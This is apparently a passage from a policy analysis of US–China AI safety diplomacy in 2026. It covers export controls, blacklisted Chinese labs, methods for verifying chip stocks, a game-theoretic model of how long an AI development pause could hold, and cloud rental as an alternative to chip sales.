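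If Bessent's version is right, the two countries have extended their 2024 pledge from nuclear weapons to all major military operations, which McGuire thought they would not do. But the pledge would be hard to apply without an agreed meaning of "major" or "involved". For example, an officer who approves a list of targets that an AI chose is involved, even if he spends only a few seconds on each.

It is less clear whether the new dialogue held the exchange due that month. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange. Xinhua's report and Bessent's public remarks after Shenzhen both describe a conversation between the leaders and mention no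 session of experts. If that conversation was the November exchange, it had little of the technical content Bessent had led people to expect.

### Blacklisted participants in safety work

Foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, in March. It linked both to China's military modernisation.

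Both had taken part in international safety work. Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024, and the academy helped host a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. Their safety work did not make the military concerns false, but other Chinese companies learned from Zhipu's experience that signing an international safety pledge would not protect them from American sanctions. China's government has continued to object to such listings, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (October 2026).

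The list does not forbid anyone to meet these organisations or discuss published research with them, but US export law can treat the transfer of unpublished technical information as an export. An American researcher can explain a published safety test to someone from Z.ai, but might need a licence to share an unpublished version or help run it. The listings burden detailed technical exchanges most, and those exchanges would also do the most for safety.

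Some contact has continued; Z.ai, for example, answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in 2026. Exchanges that ended because of the listings are harder to identify, since universities and companies seldom announce that they cancelled a meeting on legal advice. Researchers could count joint papers, visits and workshops before and after 2025, and compare the two listed organisations with similar unlisted Chinese ones. A sharp fall for only the listed organisations would be good evidence that blacklisting cuts off safety work.

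### Pressure or concessions

McGuire wants to keep the talks strictly about safety while tightening the controls. He accepts that both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States and see safety talks as a way to obtain technology. Since they are only about eight months behind and believe they can catch up, he expects them to reject limits that would prevent it.

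He estimates that much tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on America's. He expects China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States, with its superior models, would detect and punish cheating. The alternatives he sees are to let China catch up and hope it behaves well, or to wait for a disaster that frightens both governments.

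A longer lead would also change what the United States wants, which complicates this plan. McGuire's bargain requires Washington to accept at least modest limits on its own AI just when it is furthest ahead. Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails even with a lead of several months, on the grounds that they might endanger that lead. With a two-year lead, he could become more relaxed about limits, but he might equally see no reason to negotiate.

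McGuire also draws on the Cold War, writing that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, so a large lead does not rule out an agreement. But by his account, fear of catastrophe brought the two sides together. The first treaty to limit their long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the hotline, but the Cold War record gives less reason to expect that a wide American lead would produce something like the missile treaty.

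Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks tighter controls on AI inputs will damage US–China talks on AI safety. He was replying to Anthropic's policy paper, which calls for both stricter controls and more discussion of safety with China. In his view, Anthropic does not explain how the discussion would survive the diplomatic consequences of the controls. He argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

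Triolo objects to both the denial and the accusations, but a government could enforce its chip controls without describing every Chinese advance as stolen. The events of 2026 do not refute his prediction, which is about technical exchanges. Officials did hold talks after a summer of such accusations, but neither government has so far described a technical exchange in any detail.

The writer Sebastian Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and suggests that Washington consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. He argues that the United States should not treat the controls as non-negotiable, since they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

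Lifting the controls is worth only as much to China as the controls hurt it. If they hurt it little, the United States could not get much of a pact by lifting them. The evidence on computing power suggests that they hurt China a good deal, which makes the offer more attractive to Beijing but also means Washington would be giving up more. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, so a serious offer would probably have to include a better chip, such as Nvidia's B30A, which the United States has so far refused to sell.

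The order of events also matters in Mallaby's proposal, because the United States cannot take chips back once it has delivered them, whereas China could stop cooperating at any time. Washington could reduce that risk by supplying chips in instalments, each one after China had completed a safety step. China would face the opposite risk, that a new president or a new dispute would end the deliveries after it had opened its laboratories. The changes in US policy since 2025 give it good reason to worry about that.

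### How China sees the controls

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold back their economy. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to the remote-computing rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He and China's commerce ministry both said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. Beijing therefore seems to think a better relationship should bring some restraint on export controls, while Washington treats the two as separate subjects.

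The suspicion extends to safety agreements. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the Chinese army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. To someone who holds that view, a US request for limits on AI looks like another form of containment, because the US is also withholding chips. McGuire takes the strategists' view as a reason to expect bad faith from China. It could also be a reason for the US to propose limits that visibly bind its own companies.

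This disagreement is partly about whether export controls count as a safety measure. Anthropic and McGuire argue that they do, because a longer American lead would leave more time for testing and make a later agreement easier. A Chinese official can reply that the controls are unconditional, since no improvement in Z.ai's testing would entitle it to buy a restricted chip.

The reply fairly describes the purpose of the controls but does not establish their effect, since a policy adopted for commercial or military advantage can still delay a dangerous system. The purpose does matter for diplomacy, however. As long as safety practice does not affect access to chips, American officials will find it hard to persuade their Chinese counterparts that the controls are about safety, and a Chinese official who argues for more safety work cannot promise his superiors anything in return.

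### What the record shows about denial

The simplest reading is that the talks continued despite US restrictions on chips. The strongest evidence is from November, when China protested against a new restriction, threatened to retaliate, and two days later called for closer coordination on AI safety. China sometimes suspends talks to punish the United States, as it did with arms control discussions in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It did not publicly suspend the AI dialogue over chips.

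But the November meeting was hard to cancel, because China was hosting a regional summit and the leaders also had tariffs, fraud and Taiwan to discuss. A technical meeting on AI alone would be much easier for China to postpone, so it would be a better test of how much the controls damage cooperation. No such meeting appears to have taken place in November. That is consistent with damage, but slow planning or lack of interest in Washington could also explain it.

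Bessent favours a second reading, that American strength brought China into the talks. He told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. But he was talking about the American lead and did not say how much of it came from export controls. McGuire's account also counts against this reading, because he writes that the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. If so, export controls were not needed to persuade China to talk, although they may have given it another reason, which was to ask for chips.

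The timing suggests that Washington's attitude changed more than Beijing's. China was willing to meet in 2024, and the long gap that followed covered most of Trump's first year and a half back in office. American interest grew in 2026, the year Mythos appeared, and the September agreement followed weeks of calls in the United States for stricter regulation. More dangerous models and domestic pressure could explain the return to talks even if the controls had no effect on it.

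The third reading, that talks took place but stayed shallow, fits the public record best. After two and a half years, the two governments have one pledge on nuclear weapons, a possible pledge on other military uses, a plan for further talks, and an incident channel with no published definition of "incident". They have not announced any limit on what a developer may build or release.

The shallowness of the talks does not by itself show that exclusion was to blame. According to McGuire, China had long refused substantive arms control with the United States, so its reluctance to accept limits predates the chip controls. Washington has also chosen to keep the agenda narrow, because Trump and Kratsios reject international rules that would constrain American companies. Both obstacles would remain even if the United States lifted every control. Exclusion has probably made the talks somewhat worse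 by giving China a grievance to raise and by complicating technical contact with blacklisted organisations, but nothing in the record suggests that it was the main obstacle.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Who attends.** If China sends engineers to the next session and they discuss testing methods, the remote-computing rule has not prevented serious talks. If it sends diplomats who demand chips, as McGuire says it did in Geneva, the critics will have a stronger case.
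- **How China talks to others.** China could discuss safety in detail with countries that have no chip controls against it, such as Singapore or Brazil. If those discussions stay just as shallow, American exclusion is not the cause.
- **What happens after each new restriction.** One cancelled meeting could have many causes. A pattern in which China postpones technical sessions after new chip rules, but not after other disputes, would be much harder to explain away.
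- **A real offer.** Washington could offer a limited number of better chips in return for one specific step, such as allowing outside experts to test an unreleased Chinese model. Mallaby's view implies that China might accept and comply. McGuire's implies that it would refuse, or take the chips and evade the test.

The offer would be the most informative of these because it would also show whether conditional exclusion can work on China. It would need a test that both sides trusted, and neither government has publicly proposed one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will be a large part of the agenda. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with a smaller step, an exchange of technical information that reveals no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

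## What exclusion does to verification

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. Most verification proposals focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them and they are easier to find than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that a state's declared data centres do only what the state says they do, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. Exclusion mainly affects the search for undeclared chips, because it changes where a state gets its chips and who has a record of them.

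### Ways of checking an agreement

Verification can start with counting AI chips at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that follows every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists further checks at the factories, including cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees.

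Location checks can show whether a chip is still in the country its buyer named. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a method in which servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem nearer, he would have to copy the secret key that identifies the chip onto another machine. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100.

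Sellers and cloud companies also keep records of their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its survey of the largest data centres located only 15% of them, and a sales record is out of date as soon as the buyer resells the chips. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a data centre there to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

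On-site inspectors can count chips and monitor their activity. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices to the cables between chips, or measuring electricity use, to check whether this activity matches what the state declared. Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing chips, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding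 its facilities.

| Method | Chips bought or rented abroad | Chips made at home |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from the factory | Supplier countries can do it alone | Inspectors need access to the state's factories |
| Location checks | The seller can build them in | The state's own chipmakers must add them |
| Sales and cloud records | Foreign companies hold them | No foreign company holds any |
| Site inspection | The state must consent | The state must consent |
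| Intelligence | Trade records help agencies know where to look | Agencies have fewer leads |

### What home-made chips take away

The table suggests that exclusion could undermine verification if it leads a state to make its own chips, because the coalition cannot track those chips from the factory or require its own monitoring features in them. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that restricting and controlling chips may push China into building a separate chip industry and reduce the trust that an agreement needs.

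Exclusion also creates a market for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks supply about a third of China's compute. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that investigators may be unable to detect these chips because they lack formal records. They are probably even harder to count than chips made in China, since inspectors have no known factory to start from.

Outsiders can still estimate what a state makes for itself, as Epoch AI did for Huawei. But Epoch AI's figure for 2025 was four times the US commerce secretary's, and a gap that large would be a serious problem for an inspector checking China's declaration.

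Foreign supply would do less to verify an agreement between the United States and China than the table implies, because it helps only the United States. The sales records for American data centres belong to American companies and their suppliers, and China would have to trust them. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. Monitoring features inside a chip also reassure only those who trust its maker. Both countries would therefore have to rely heavily on site inspections and jointly vetted devices, which could also work on Chinese chips.

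Sales records would still help inspectors check what China declared at the start. If the records showed a million chips and China declared 700,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 300,000. Without the records, a false declaration would be much harder to challenge.

Withholding chipmaking machines has a different effect from withholding chips. Barnett wants governments to control exports of these machines, because a few large factories are easier to monitor than many scattered ones. A coalition that cared mainly about verification might therefore withhold the machines but supply chips it could track. Current US controls restrict both.

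### Fewer chips, but more of them uncounted

Exclusion also leaves inspectors with fewer chips to find. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Exclusion therefore makes verification harder only if the unmonitored share grows by a larger factor than the total stock shrinks.

Suppose a state that trades freely has a million chips, each as powerful as an H100, and inspectors miss 5% of them. Suppose also that exclusion would cut its stock to 400,000. The last column of the table shows how long the uncounted chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations if they all worked together and each performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A run of that size would take about 28 times as many calculations as DeepSeek used for V3.1.

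| | Total chips | Uncounted share | Uncounted chips | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Exclusion, good count | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 | 72 days |
| Exclusion, break-even | 400,000 | 12.5% | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Exclusion, poor count | 400,000 | 30% | 120,000 | 24 days |

The 30% in the last row could be an average over chips from different sources. Suppose inspectors miss 5% of the state's 100,000 legally imported chips, 20% of its 200,000 home-made chips, and 75% of its 100,000 smuggled chips. Smuggled chips then account for 75,000 of the 120,000 missed chips. Without smuggling, the number missed would be 45,000, slightly fewer than under free trade. If smuggling continued but inspectors gained access to the state's factories and missed only 5% of its home-made chips, the number missed would still be 90,000.

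These numbers are invented, but they suggest that smuggling could damage verification more than domestic production does, at least while domestic production is small. As China makes more of its own chips, the share of those chips that inspectors miss will matter more.

The number of chips a state can safely leave uncounted also falls over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 40,000 uncounted chips could do next year what 120,000 can do now. Their proposed agreement would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips.

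A coalition that denies chips to a state can also offer them in exchange for inspections, as in the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes. The inspections would help with hidden chips only if they covered chips the state made or smuggled as well as those it bought. The American nuclear export rule of 1978 was similarly broad, covering all of a buyer's facilities.

A state that has learned to make its own chips has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips, and it is harder to inspect. A coalition that plans to offer this trade therefore has reason to offer it early.

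### Nvidia's H20 and the Chip Security Act

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how a buyer may react when the seller's government wants to monitor the chips it buys. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated that July, listed site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and location checks among the possible methods. The same month, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected hidden controls in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but the Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying them.

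Beijing also had a commercial reason to reject the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers. It later became more flexible about Nvidia's chips. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reported that China might let Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000 of the more powerful H200s, less than half the number they had requested. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, analysts thought China wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

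If China had been convinced that Nvidia's chips contained hidden controls, it probably would not have considered buying so many. The suspicion was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although it gave officials a respectable reason to favour domestic chips. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company itself would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

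Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the charges against Supermicro's co-founder. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

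On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet published the final text when he wrote.

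The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and would let it choose audits instead of location checks. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, or put them back, as the Malaysian case suggests.

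The act would mostly track chips in third countries, because the United States will sell almost no advanced chips to China. It could still help with a later agreement. In the example above, smuggled chips made up most of the uncounted stock, and better tracking would make it harder to smuggle more. But it would not help locate chips already in China.

### How long an agreement could last

An agreement may become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which a leading country and a follower stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development. The agreement deters this only if the other country is likely enough to find out and restart its own programme in time.

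In the model, the follower starts six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes the gap by *a* each month, and borrowed ideas close a fraction δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

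ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

The pause keeps the leader's capability lead, *G*, constant, but both countries go on adding chips, so a follower that cheats later can do its own research faster. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The leader therefore has less time to detect cheating and respond the longer the pause lasts.

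Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats without timely detection, and 1.0 if both race or if its rival detects its cheating in time. A country therefore expects no gain from cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the time available for detection shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive and costly monitoring. Each country gains only 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

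| Change to the example | Latest month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race, instead of 50% | 2.9 |

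A lead in compute gives the leader more time to respond. If the follower had as much compute but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Exclusion can therefore make possible an agreement that would fail between equals. But further restrictions have a modest effect. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent limits on hardware, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the spread of ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months.

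A lead can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader would probably win a race, the pause preserves an imbalance that the follower could overturn by cheating. The last row of the table shows how much this can shorten an agreement.

Gan does not consider whether exclusion makes monitoring more expensive, but this would matter in the model because the catch-up time that an agreement needs rises in proportion to the cost of monitoring. Hardware limits that lengthen the catch-up time by 12.5%, from 12 months to 13.5, therefore leave less margin at the start if they raise monitoring costs by more than 12.5%. If they doubled those costs, the agreement would need a catch-up time of 13.8 months, which is longer than 13.5, so the pause could not begin.

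The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Deterrence here requires only a 32% chance of detection, so an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Detecting 90% of attempts would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this example. The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the scenario the model is based on, a pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to do so.

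An agreement could give both sides more time by limiting the production of new chips, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would do. But inspectors would then need access to China's factories, and exclusion makes those factories more important by encouraging China to rely on its own chips.

### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

A coalition could refuse to sell chips to a state but let that state's companies rent them in foreign data centres. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post defending the US controls, proposes giving Chinese companies broad cloud access while monitoring for dangerous uses. Barnett likewise recommends cloud access over direct sales to small buyers, because it keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can track.

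Renting would avoid some of the problems that exclusion creates. The cloud company would know where the chips were and how much computing each customer used, and could cut off access within a day. Chinese companies would also have less reason to smuggle chips. If renting replaced half of the smuggled chips in the earlier example, the uncounted total would fall from 120,000 to 82,500.

The weakness of renting is that once a Chinese company has downloaded the weights of a finished model, ending its access to the data centre does not take the model away. The cloud company would therefore have to identify a dangerous training run before it finished. It can easily measure the size of a run, but it might have to examine the customer's code and data to learn the run's purpose. Barnett says that monitoring which can distinguish training from ordinary use has not progressed much beyond prototypes.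 Without such monitoring, renting would give up much of the delay that denial achieves.

China would also have reasons to refuse. Its armed forces would not run secret projects in an American company's data centre, so they would still want Chinese-made chips. The coalition would therefore learn least about secret military work, which worried it most. Chinese companies would reveal their activities to a rival country without learning anything about American laboratories. They would also remember that Washington suddenly cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes that China would probably find the arrangement condescending.

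American policy has moved the other way. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners. The government's licence rule for remote computing followed the same month. As a small trial under that rule, Washington could license a Chinese company to rent a fixed amount of computing power if the company reported its large training runs and let outsiders test the resulting models before release. China would be more likely to accept if American companies in the same data centre had to meet the same terms.
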